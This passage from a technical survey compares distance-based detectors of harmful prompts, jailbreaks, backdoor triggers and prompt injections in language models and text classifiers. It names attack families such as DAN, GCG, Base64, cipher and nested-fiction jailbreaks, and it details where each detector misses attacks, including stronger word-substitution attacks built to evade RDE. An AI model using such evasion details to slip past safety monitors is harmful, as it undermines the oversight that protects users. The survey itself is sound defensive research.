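where $b$ is a constant. This has the form $w\cdot h+b$, so at each layer MLPM is a linear probe whose weights come directly from the means and the covariance. In the three-point example it reduces to $4h_1-8$, where $h_1$ is the horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate has dropped out, so a prompt at $(0,500)$ gets the same score as one at $(0,0)$. MLPM therefore never raises an alarm merely because a prompt is strange, unless the strangeness happens to lie along its weights.

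MLPM turns each layer's result into a probability of harm and combines the layers in a weighted sum. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, sets many weights to zero, so only the most useful layers contribute. The extra computation is negligible because the chat model computes the hidden states anyway.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on the WildGuard training data and averaged its F1 over eight benchmarks. The average was 90.2 with OLMo2-7B as the chat model, 88.3 with Llama-8B, 87.6 with Mistral-7B and 86.0 with Qwen3-8B. Among guard models, WildGuard scored 88.9, Granite Guardian scored 85.6 and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.6. MLPM uses a small set of stored vectors, yet it scored higher than the fine-tuned WildGuard model with OLMo2 and came within three points of it with the other chat models.

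However, the average score favors detectors that flag too many prompts. Two of the eight benchmarks contain no safe prompts, and a third, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 safe ones. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 100 on the first two and 95.0 on WildJailbreak. ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot, is more informative because it has 2,491 safe prompts and 362 harmful ones. MLPM scored between 64.4 and 76.5 on it, depending on the chat model, and WildGuard scored 70.1.

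These four versions wrongly flagged about 1% of prompts, averaged over seven harmless collections. They flagged none of the school mathematics problems or programming tasks, but between 1.5% and 3.9% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca. The choice of chat model can greatly affect the false alarm rate. With a version of Llama-8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek, MLPM flagged 51% of the exam questions in MMLU.

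Most of MLPM's accuracy came from using the covariance. With only the last layer, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 by 6 to 10 points, and adding more layers raised it by another 0.6 to 3.4. The last-layer Mahalanobis classifier outperformed logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, by 1 to 2.6 points on three chat models but was slightly worse on Mistral. MLPM also needs little data, reaching an average F1 of 84 to 87 after training on 1,000 examples.

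But MLPM does depend on which harmful examples it is trained on. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained it on the WildGuard data with Llama-8B, it caught 99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. When they trained it on ToxicChat instead, it caught 62%. On the WildGuard test set, the versions for all four chat models misclassified 24% of the prompts about stereotypes and discrimination and 17% of those about fraud and illegal activities, but none of those about violence or cyberattacks. Prompts about stereotypes and fraud probably look more like ordinary requests, as the prompt at $(1,0)$ does.

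In an end-to-end test, the chat model refused every prompt that MLPM flagged. On Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 78.3% to 15.9%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%.

### Far from both clusters

A margin doesn't show whether a prompt is close to either cluster. *AdaptiveGuard* checks this by flagging prompts that are far from both the safe and the unsafe mean. In the three-point example with a threshold of 3, it flags $(0,5)$ and $(-5,0)$, which are both 5 from the nearest mean, but still misses $(1,0)$.

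Guard models often fail on new formats. Llama Guard caught 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% of harmful requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. AdaptiveGuard therefore updates its guard model after each alarm, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a few added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

The guard is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It was trained on short safe and unsafe prompts from a collection called Aegis, plus about 17,000 jailbreaks for an extra objective that teaches the network to be less confident on unusual inputs. It had therefore already seen jailbreaks before it was tested on ten attacks. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, the distance score caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks at a precision of 96.8%. This implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary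 Aegis prompts in the test, or 3.5%, although the threshold would flag only 1% of the training prompts.

For each attack, the guard was updated on one jailbreak at a time and then tested on 50 others of the same kind. It reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for Llama Guard under the same procedure. Zulu translations and Base64 required more updates. After the updates, the guard's F1 on the original Aegis prompts was still about 85, whereas retraining all parameters reduced it to 80.

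However, every prompt in these updates was a jailbreak that the detector had correctly flagged. In real traffic, harmless but novel prompts, such as the one at $(0,5)$, would also trigger updates. If the guard learned to treat them as unsafe, it would keep raising false alarms on similar prompts. The experiment could not have revealed this problem because it included no harmless prompts in the formats of the attacks. For example, a guard that blocked everything written in Zulu would have scored perfectly on the Zulu attack. An operator could avoid the problem by having a person label the flagged prompts before the guard learns from them. The operator could then add the harmless ones to the clean set, so similar prompts would no longer be far from it.

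## Which representation to measure: model, layer, token and training

The same distance formula can catch nearly all unfamiliar texts or very few, depending on the vectors it measures. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) used single sentences from film reviews as the reference set and full-length reviews as the unfamiliar texts. They set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar sentences passed. With vectors from RoBERTa as released, Mahalanobis distance missed 0.01% of the full-length reviews. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentences as positive or negative, the same formula missed 91.3%.

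### How fine-tuning removes distinctions

The full reviews in this test averaged 230 tokens and the sentences 19, so any vector that records length is enough to tell them apart. But classifying film reviews doesn't require their length, so the training task didn't reward keeping that information.

Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes information from a model's vectors by training small classifiers on them at successive stages. One predicted the length of a text, and another whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and detection of the full reviews also got worse. This is only a correlation, but a further experiment supports the idea that losing this information harms detection. Training the output layer first and then the rest of the network preserves more of the original features. This reduced the average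 miss rate from 81.0% to 60.3% over four tests in which texts changed mainly in source and style.

Scaling a direction down does not by itself make an unfamiliar text harder to detect, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the familiar texts. Suppose one coordinate records length, with a standard deviation of 1 among familiar texts, and an unfamiliar text lies 6 from the mean. If fine-tuning divides the coordinate by 10, the standard deviation becomes 0.1 and the text lies 0.6 from the mean, so its distance is still 6. But if variation unrelated to length, with a standard deviation of 0.5, also enters the coordinate, the combined standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}\approx0.51$, and the distance falls to about 1.2, which is ordinary for a familiar text.

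### Unfamiliar style and unfamiliar meaning

Fine-tuning has the opposite effect when the unfamiliar texts differ in meaning but not in style. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested both cases in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, also with RoBERTa. The table combines some of their results with those of Chen and colleagues. All the results use Mahalanobis distance and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts.

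| Test by | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Main difference | Missed, original RoBERTa | Missed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia (RTE) | Source and style | 0% | 28.5% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | Full film reviews | Single review sentences | Source and style | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tweets | Wikipedia comments | Source and style | 44.4% | 88.5% |
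| Uppaal and colleagues | News in some categories | News in other categories | Meaning | 93.9% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Some CLINC150 intents | Other CLINC150 intents | Meaning | 73.3% | 12.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Some ROSTD intents | Other ROSTD intents | Meaning | 31.3% | 1.1% |

This resolves the apparent conflict with Podolskiy and colleagues, who got their best results from fine-tuned vectors. Their unfamiliar requests had new intents but were still requests to an assistant, as in the last two rows.

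Uppaal and colleagues found that in the original RoBERTa, the class means of the newsgroup posts were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, measured from the origin, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own class mean. The posts therefore formed a single cluster, and texts from elsewhere fell outside it. After fine-tuning for one pass through the training data, the class means were 91 degrees apart, and unfamiliar texts tended to fall between the clusters they most resembled. Further training made these texts harder to detect. With one training method, the AUROC for the RTE texts fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten, while accuracy on the newsgroup task rose from 80.7% to 86.1%.

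With news categories, the articles form a single cluster before fine-tuning, and the unfamiliar ones lie inside it. Mahalanobis distance on these original vectors had an AUROC of 0.550. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.816 on the same vectors, probably because it can use local differences that are lost when an article is compared only with class means. Fine-tuning raised the two AUROCs to 0.877 and 0.925.

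The original RoBERTa's near-perfect results come from easy comparisons, since newsgroup posts differ from the other collections in many superficial ways. On the harder pair of tweets and Wikipedia comments, it missed 44% of the comments when tweets were the reference set, and 74% of the tweets when comments were the reference set.

An attack on a chat model can involve either kind of change. Base64 completely changes the form of a request, whereas a polite request for help with a fraud differs from ordinary requests mainly in meaning. A detector could use two encoders to handle both. Chen and colleagues' detector, GNOME, computes one Mahalanobis distance in the original RoBERTa and another in the fine-tuned version, rescales both to the same mean and spread on familiar texts, and averages them. Over eight tests, four of each kind, GNOME missed 36.5% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 50.3%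 for the original vectors and 57.4% for the fine-tuned ones. It requires a second pass through a model. Averaging the distances from two fine-tuned models takes the same amount of computation but still missed 56.1%, so the gain came from combining different features.

None of these tests included attacks or chat models. Safety training is also a kind of fine-tuning, and it rewards a model for distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer. It may therefore help distance scores detect harmful meaning, much as training on intents helped them detect new intents, but it may also make the model discard other signs that a prompt is unusual.

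### The protected model or a separate encoder

A separate embedding model works with any chat model, and its reference set remains valid when the operator replaces the chat model. However, its vectors don't show how the chat model represents a prompt. If the chat model can decode Base64 and the embedding model can't, only the chat model's hidden states can reflect the decoded request.

That advantage varies between chat models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tested one distance-based detector on four of them, using the same 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The detector flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B, 61% on Gemma-2-9B, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B.

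A larger encoder can perform worse. In the eight tests by Chen and colleagues, the average miss rate with the original vectors was 50.3% for RoBERTa-base and 71.2% for RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters. BERT's average miss rate was 67.8%; it is about the size of RoBERTa-base but was trained on less varied data. Ganguly and colleagues' detector T3 also did much worse on one set of offensive posts with larger embedding models.

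A fair comparison between hidden states and separate embeddings would use the same prompts and the same score for both. Hua and colleagues came close when they compared Mahalanobis distance on LLaVA's hidden states with JailDAM, which uses separate CLIP embeddings. The hidden states did better, but JailDAM also computes a different score, so the choice of representation may not explain the gap.

### One token or an average

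The choice of token hardly matters when the unfamiliar texts are very different from the reference set. Uppaal and colleagues compared RoBERTa's vector for the first token with an average over all tokens, using newsgroup posts as the reference set and nearest-neighbour distance as the score. With either vector, the method detected every text from six other collections. On a seventh collection, of full film reviews, it missed 1.9% of texts with the first-token vector and 0.8% with the average.

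The choice of token does matter on harder tests. When Chen and colleagues replaced the first token with the average over all tokens, the miss rate for changes in meaning fell from 70.7% to 56.4%, and averaging over the first and last layers as well reduced it to 47.5%. For changes in style, both averages raised the miss rate from 29.9% to about 36%. These figures are only a rough guide for chat models, because RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions, so its first token can attend to the whole text, while in a chat model only the last token can.

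A detector can also score every position separately. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in robot-control models, fits separate Mahalanobis statistics to each token position and takes the largest squared distance. The paper reports that this works better and suggests this is because vectors are distributed differently at different positions. Those models produce a fixed number of tokens, but prompts vary in length, so the fortieth token may be the middle of one prompt and the end of another. Taking a maximum can also increase false alarms, as it did with Doda's probe.

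### Why middle layers often separate best

Harmful and harmless requests are often easiest to tell apart in a transformer's intermediate layers. The first layers have done little to combine words into a meaning, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token. Using pairs of prompts with almost the same wording, Hua and colleagues chose layers in the middle of LLaVA and about three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-VL.

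Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a similar pattern using entropy instead of distance. At each layer and token, they converted the hidden state into a prediction of the next token and computed the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how consistently entropy rose or fell along the prompt. The table shows the average AUROC of this measure over six pairings of collections of harmful and harmless prompts.

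| Model | About 69% of the way through | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.796 | 0.458 |

Nikolenko and colleagues suggest that the final layer reorganises the information for output. This fits Gemma well, but Qwen3 showed hardly any loss to explain. Entropy fell along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but rose in Gemma.

Their results are weaker evidence about harm than about format. A related measure, the share of steps on which entropy moves in the expected direction, had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama and Qwen3. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.35 on both models, which means the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

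Non-transformer models can behave differently. Mamba updates a running state instead of using attention, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and benign prompts separate early in Mamba and more clearly with depth. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, also found distinct patterns across layers in both the transformer GPT-J and Mamba2, though they call their findings preliminary.

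The best layer also depends on the attack. Min and colleagues found that jailbreaks with odd character strings or conspicuous templates stood out most in layers 0 to 5, while harmful requests in plain wording stood out most in layers 12 to 23. Strange text therefore seems to stand out before the model has processed much of its meaning.

They also say the signals for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is supposed to process, are in the middle layers. But in their own results, the strongest signals for text instructions injected into questions about code were in the late layers on three of the four models.

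### Combining changes across all layers

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that Mahalanobis detectors typically use a single layer and token position. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), the detector of Min and colleagues, avoids choosing a layer by using them all. While the model processes the prompt, LCF takes the last token's hidden state at every layer and computes the change from each layer to the next,

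$$\delta_\ell=h^{\ell+1}-h^\ell.$$

This is the update that attention and the small network add at that layer. From 200 clean prompts, LCF estimates a mean $\mu_{\ell,j}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ for every dimension $j$ of the change. It then computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance at each layer,

$$s_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_j\Big(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\Big)^2}.$$

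With only 200 prompts, a full covariance would be impractical. Next, LCF expresses each $s_\ell$ as a number of standard deviations above or below its clean average, which gives one value $z_\ell$ per layer. The last step is a second Mahalanobis distance, now over 28 to 48 layers instead of thousands of dimensions:

$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z)}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the clean average and $\hat\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. LCF flags a prompt if $D$ exceeds the 90th percentile of the clean scores. When LCF scores a clean prompt, it leaves that prompt out of the covariance estimate to avoid underestimating the score.

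The second distance also lets LCF flag vectors very near the mean, which ordinary Mahalanobis scoring does not flag. Such a vector gives an unusually low $s_\ell$, which raises $D$ just as an unusually high one does.

Combining layers this way makes LCF most sensitive to layers that break their usual relationship. Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.8 on clean prompts. $D$ is 2.1 if both are 2 standard deviations above average, but 6.3 if one is 2 above and the other 2 below. LCF can detect a deviation spread over several correlated layers, as Min and colleagues emphasise, but it gives such a deviation less weight than it would if the layers were independent.

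The jailbreak test used 50 prompts from the "DAN" family (which tell the model to act as an AI without rules), 200 requests with optimised strings of odd characters (GCG), and 50 requests with a softer role-play. The plain requests used no jailbreak technique.

| Model | DAN | GCG | Role-play | Plain harmful requests | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 65.5% | 62% | 27% | 13% |
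| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 84.5% | 100% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 99% | 94% | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 92% | 22% |

Detection was good for a method that used no examples of attacks, but the false-alarm rate exceeded its 10% target on every model and was far too high for blocking prompts automatically. The test also lacked harmless role-plays and harmless requests in the same short form as the harmful ones, so some prompts may have been flagged because of their format.

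Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, a supervised detector that also uses the model's internal signals, which they trained on labelled examples of each attack. LLMScan's AUROC on the plain harmful requests was 0.981 to 0.999, against 0.647 to 0.937 for LCF, so the models' internal computations contained more information about harm than LCF extracted. But LLMScan needed 65 to 113 passes through the model per prompt, while LCF reuses the pass that the model makes anyway and slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

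The clearest evidence for using every layer comes from tests on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear when the prompt contains a trigger. Min and colleagues compared LCF with a version that used only the third-from-last layer, on 14 backdoors per model.

| Model | Triggers missed, one layer | Triggers missed, all layers | Clean flagged, one layer | Clean flagged, all layers |
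|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers made a large difference only on Qwen2.5-7B, where the signal for several backdoors was in the middle layers. On the other models, it did about as well as using the single layer, with somewhat more false alarms on two of them. It is mainly useful when an operator doesn't know which layer to use.

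LCF also caught every text instruction injected into emails and questions about code, with a false alarm rate of 13% to 19%. For this test, Min and colleagues drew the clean prompts from the same kind of email or code question, because a general set of instructions did not transfer. Code injected into questions about code was harder to detect, with detection rates from 43% on Llama-3 to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

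### Following the distance while the answer is generated

*TrajGuard* measures hidden states while the model is writing its answer. Its premise is that a jailbreak can disguise a request but not the harmful answer it produces. In the paper's plots of hidden states at the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often overlapped with benign prompts. As the model wrote, the jailbreaks' hidden states drifted towards the region of openly malicious requests, almost at once in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

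LCF detected many jailbreaks before the first token of the answer, so the overlap may depend partly on how it is measured. TrajGuard keeps only the 64 directions in which hidden states vary most, whereas LCF gives extra weight to dimensions with little variation. LCF could therefore detect a prompt that TrajGuard misses if the prompt is unusual mainly along those dimensions.

Before deployment, TrajGuard fits one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones at each layer. It then selects eight layers using a separate set of jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, it measures how far the vector must move in a random direction to leave the malicious region, and it ranks layers higher when this distance is small. This criterion is odd because the distance is zero for a jailbreak already outside the malicious region. A layer where jailbreaks look nothing like malicious requests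 would therefore rank highest, even though the detector works by measuring closeness to malicious requests.

During generation, TrajGuard repeats these steps for every new token:

1. At each selected layer, average the hidden states of the last three tokens and project the result onto the 64 directions.
2. Subtract the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious centre from the distance to the benign centre.
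3. Average this margin over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. Call the result $\bar r_t$.
4. Update a running score, $p_t=0.8\,p_{t-1}+0.2\,\bar r_t$.
5. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a language model whether the conversation so far is safe.

The running score changes gradually. If $\bar r_t$ jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, $p_t$ is 2 after one token, 4.9 after three and 8.9 after ten. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign validation data. In the main experiments, the protected model is also the judge. If it outputs "safe", the running score returns to zero and generation continues.

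The tests combined 100 harmful requests with 12 kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the share of attacks that produced an answer GPT-4o classified as harmful. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, checked only the prompts.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

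On the larger Qwen3-32B, 5% of attacks succeeded. (The appendix prints this as 0.05%, but it also lists rates such as 0.18% for single attacks, which is impossible with 100 requests each.)

TrajGuard saw part of the answer, so these results don't show that its distances are better than a guard model. A guard model that checked the same partial answers would be a fairer comparison. TrajGuard also relied on the judge to limit false alarms. On Vicuna, it raised the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points over the undefended model without the judge, but by only 1 point with it. The distance score triggered 0.06 calls to the judge per ordinary instruction but 0.47 per question in XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous.

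The distances clearly saved time. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, without a distance score, gave the same false-alarm rate but added 750 milliseconds per answer of up to 128 tokens. The full system added 190 milliseconds, and the distance calculations alone added 0.8 milliseconds. The paper doesn't report how many attacks the fixed schedule would have stopped, so it is unclear whether the distances also improved detection.

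Ciphers are a good test of the premise because the model has to decode the hidden request to answer it. TrajGuard cut the success rate of cipher attacks from 39% to 13% on Vicuna, but only from 20% to 14% on Llama-3.1. When a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks replaced the original judge, the rates fell to 7% and 6%. So for at least some of the attacks that succeeded under the original judge, the distance score had triggered an alarm that the judge then classified as false.

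Detection typically took 18 to 33 tokens, and about 86 for DeepInception, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction. An operator who streams answers would have to hold back that much text to keep users from seeing the beginning of a harmful answer. Requiring fewer consecutive alarms speeds up detection but reduces precision. On Vicuna, acting on a single token above the threshold reduced successful attacks from 5% to 2%, but added false alarms rose from 1.5 to 8.9 percentage points.

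## Detecting word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

Many of the tests described so far took their clean and harmful texts from different sources, so a detector could do well just by recognising the source. Older research on text classifiers largely avoided this problem. An attacker takes an ordinary text, such as a film review, and swaps a few words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its label. The attacked texts therefore come from the same collection as the clean ones and have almost the same length, topic and style. The protected models were mostly BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which are tiny by current standards and can't hold a conversation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, as a well-controlled test of whether attacked texts fall outside the region of clean texts in a model's representation space.

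*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that later papers reused. It covers IMDB (film reviews), Yelp (restaurant reviews), AG-News (news items on four topics) and SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews). An attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's label from correct to incorrect and the altered text passes the attack's own similarity checks. The benchmark includes four attacks. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with near-synonyms, BAE uses replacements suggested by BERT, and TF-adj is TextFooler with stricter limits on changes in meaning. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 91.9% to 0.6%, while TF-adj reduced it only to 84.2%.

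In the main tests, Yoo and colleagues drew the clean texts and the texts they attacked as separate random samples from one collection. The AUROCs were about the same when the clean set included the original of each attacked text.

### Why attacked texts land between the clusters

A fine-tuned classifier gathers the texts of each class into a cluster. A word-substitution attack starts from a text in the correct cluster, moves it towards another cluster, and stops as soon as the label changes. The text therefore usually ends up just past the boundary, where there are few clean texts.

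For example, suppose that representations have one dimension and that negative and positive reviews form equally large clusters with means of $-2$ and $2$, each with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is at 0, and the log-odds that a review at $x$ is positive are $4x$. If an attack on a negative review stops at $x=0.1$, the classifier assigns only a 60% probability to the review being positive. The review is 1.9 standard deviations from the positive mean, farther than about 94% of genuine positive reviews.

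In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) fitted Gaussians to the classes at each of the classifiers' 12 layers and used them to score how unusual attacked texts and texts from other collections were. The texts from other collections stood out from the first layer. The attacked texts looked like clean ones for the first nine layers and became clearly unusual only in the last few. This makes sense because a few synonyms hardly change a text, so their effect appears only in the layers that determine the label. The classifiers' predictions were also nearly certain for most clean texts but often uncertain for attacked ones.

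Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, provide indirect support. They masked one word at a time and measured how far a text's average last-layer vector moved. It moved about 1.9 times as far for attacked texts as for clean ones. The ratio was almost the same when they chose the masked words at random, which suggests that the instability is in the whole text's representation and not only in the swapped words.

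### Robust Density Estimation

Yoo and colleagues proposed a detector called Robust Density Estimation (RDE) along with their benchmark. Like earlier Mahalanobis detectors, RDE fits a Gaussian to each class of clean texts, but it first deals with two problems in the data.

One problem is that the covariance matrix is nearly singular. RDE starts from the 768 numbers that the classifier computes just before its output layer, and in some directions these hardly vary. Yoo and colleagues found variances as small as about $10^{-12}$, a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$. An error of 0.001 in the estimated mean along such a direction shifts a text by 1,000 standard deviations.

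RDE therefore reduces each vector to 100 numbers with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Kernel PCA does the same with each text's similarities to the stored texts, which lets it capture curved patterns as well. Apart from a centring step, the $p$-th new coordinate of a text is

$$z_p=\sum_i a_{pi}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2},$$

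where the $h_i$ are the vectors of 8,000 training texts and the weights $a_{pi}$ come from the eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between them.

The other problem is outliers, such as a training text that sits in the wrong cluster. They pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance. The Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, excludes them by computing the mean and covariance from only the most compact subset of $h$ points, which is the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures compactness because its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance describes.

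If the stored points are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 28, their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 11.8. A new point at 7 therefore has a distance of zero, although no stored point is near it. With $h=3$, MCD selects 0, 1 and 2, which have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the new point is 6 standard deviations from the mean.

Checking every subset is impossible with thousands of points. The usual algorithm starts from a small random subset, computes its mean and covariance, keeps the $h$ points with the smallest Mahalanobis distances, and repeats until the subset stops changing. RDE sets $h$ to $(N+P+1)/2$ for $N$ texts and $P$ dimensions. For a class of 4,000 texts in 100 dimensions, $h$ is about 2,050.

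RDE scores a new text by its negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian of the class that the classifier predicts. If an attack makes the classifier label a negative review as positive, RDE compares that review with genuine positive reviews. Fitting takes about 25 seconds and requires no attacked texts.

### Thirty combinations of data, attack and model

Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on BERT and RoBERTa. Two of the 32 combinations were excluded because TF-adj produced too few successful attacks on SST-2. The table gives the range over attacks and models for each collection, with a plain Gaussian on the original vectors for comparison.

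| Collection | Median length | AUROC, plain Gaussian | AUROC, RDE | Caught by RDE at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 161 | 0.924–0.953 | 0.952–0.990 | 87.8–98.9% |
| Yelp | 152 | 0.665–0.963 | 0.949–0.970 | 90.7–99.8% |
| AG-News | 44 | 0.912–0.941 | 0.939–0.975 | 84.5–98.2% |
| SST-2 | 16 | 0.768–0.844 | 0.806–0.904 | 48.0–74.1% |

RDE had the best AUROC in 29 of the 30 combinations. The other detectors were the plain Gaussian, a language model's estimate of how improbable the text is, and FGWS, the detector from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020). FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It scored highest in the remaining combination, PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for SST-2, by 0.867 to 0.866.

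Kernel PCA produced most of the improvement over the plain Gaussian. For TextFooler attacks on BERT, it raised the detection rate from 86.3% to 96.3% on IMDB and from 33.3% to 61.3% on SST-2. Adding MCD brought the rates to 96.6% and 66.1%. On AG-News, MCD slightly lowered the AUROC in four of the eight combinations.

Keeping only the main patterns of variation probably works here because attacked texts lie between the classes, and differences between classes account for much of the variation. The same step could discard useful information when detecting unknown requests, which Podolskiy and colleagues found stood out in directions where known ones hardly varied.

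Yoo and colleagues suggest that detection was worse on SST-2 because its texts are so short. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, give another reason, which is that some of the "attacks" change the meaning. They asked people to relabel attacked SST-2 sentences. People agreed with the changed label in 60% of the BAE attacks that the detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one missed attack, BAE had replaced "bright" with "bad", so the classifier was right to change its label to negative.

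Even the good results had a false-alarm rate of 10%, in tests with about as many attacked texts as clean ones. In the version with paired originals, clean texts outnumbered successful TF-adj attacks on the IMDB BERT classifier by about nine to one. The AUROC was almost unchanged, but F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.737 because a larger share of the flagged texts were clean. When Yoo and colleagues also counted failed attacks as texts to detect, the AUROC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, which often fail, because some failed attempts are nearly identical to clean texts.

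### Attacks that don't stop at the boundary

In the one-dimensional example, an attack that continues until the classifier is 90% confident ends at $x=0.55$. The attacked review is then 1.45 standard deviations from the positive mean, closer than about 15% of genuine positive reviews. Yoo and colleagues strengthened their attacks on IMDB in this way. Their attacker knows that the detector relies on class clusters but has no access to the model's parameters.

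| Attack and model | RDE, original attack | RDE, stronger attack | RDE after retraining, stronger attack | FGWS, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 0.977 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.879 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.945 | 0.905 |
| PWWS, BERT | 0.952 | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.953 |

RDE's AUROC fell by about 0.03 to 0.06. Yoo and colleagues then briefly retrained the classifier on 80 attacked texts of the original kind, to make its predictions on them as uncertain as possible. This moved such texts back towards the boundary and recovered between 28% and 64% of the drop in AUROC, with almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy. FGWS detected the stronger attacks slightly better than the original ones, probably because the stronger attacks change more words.

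Yoo and colleagues write that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade RDE by targeting its score directly. They did not run that attack, but approximated it by continuing to substitute words until the classifier was almost certain of the wrong label. The resulting texts did evade RDE, but they had more grammatical errors and were less fluent and less similar to the originals, so a human reader or another kind of detector might notice them.

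Yin and colleagues found a more serious weakness. They chose a confidence threshold so that BERT classified attacked texts about as confidently as clean ones, then measured how many TextFooler attacks each detector caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. In SNLI, their fourth dataset, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | RDE, original attack | RDE, stronger attack | Confidence, original attack | Confidence, stronger attack | ADDMU, original attack | ADDMU, stronger attack |
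|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 64.0% | 31.2% | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| AG-News | 96.0% | 71.9% | 95.2% | 82.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Yelp | 72.0% | 31.5% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 78.7% | 72.8% |
| SNLI | 46.3% | 43.1% | 56.7% | 26.8% | 68.9% | 53.6% |

Against the stronger attacks, RDE lost about half of its detections on SST-2 and more than half on Yelp, although its AUROC fell only from 0.865 to 0.815 on SST-2 and from 0.896 to 0.827 on Yelp. People rated how well these attacks preserved meaning at 3.90 out of 5 on SST-2, compared with 3.96 for the original attacks, and grammatical errors hardly increased. Bad writing may therefore be a sign of only the most extreme attacks.

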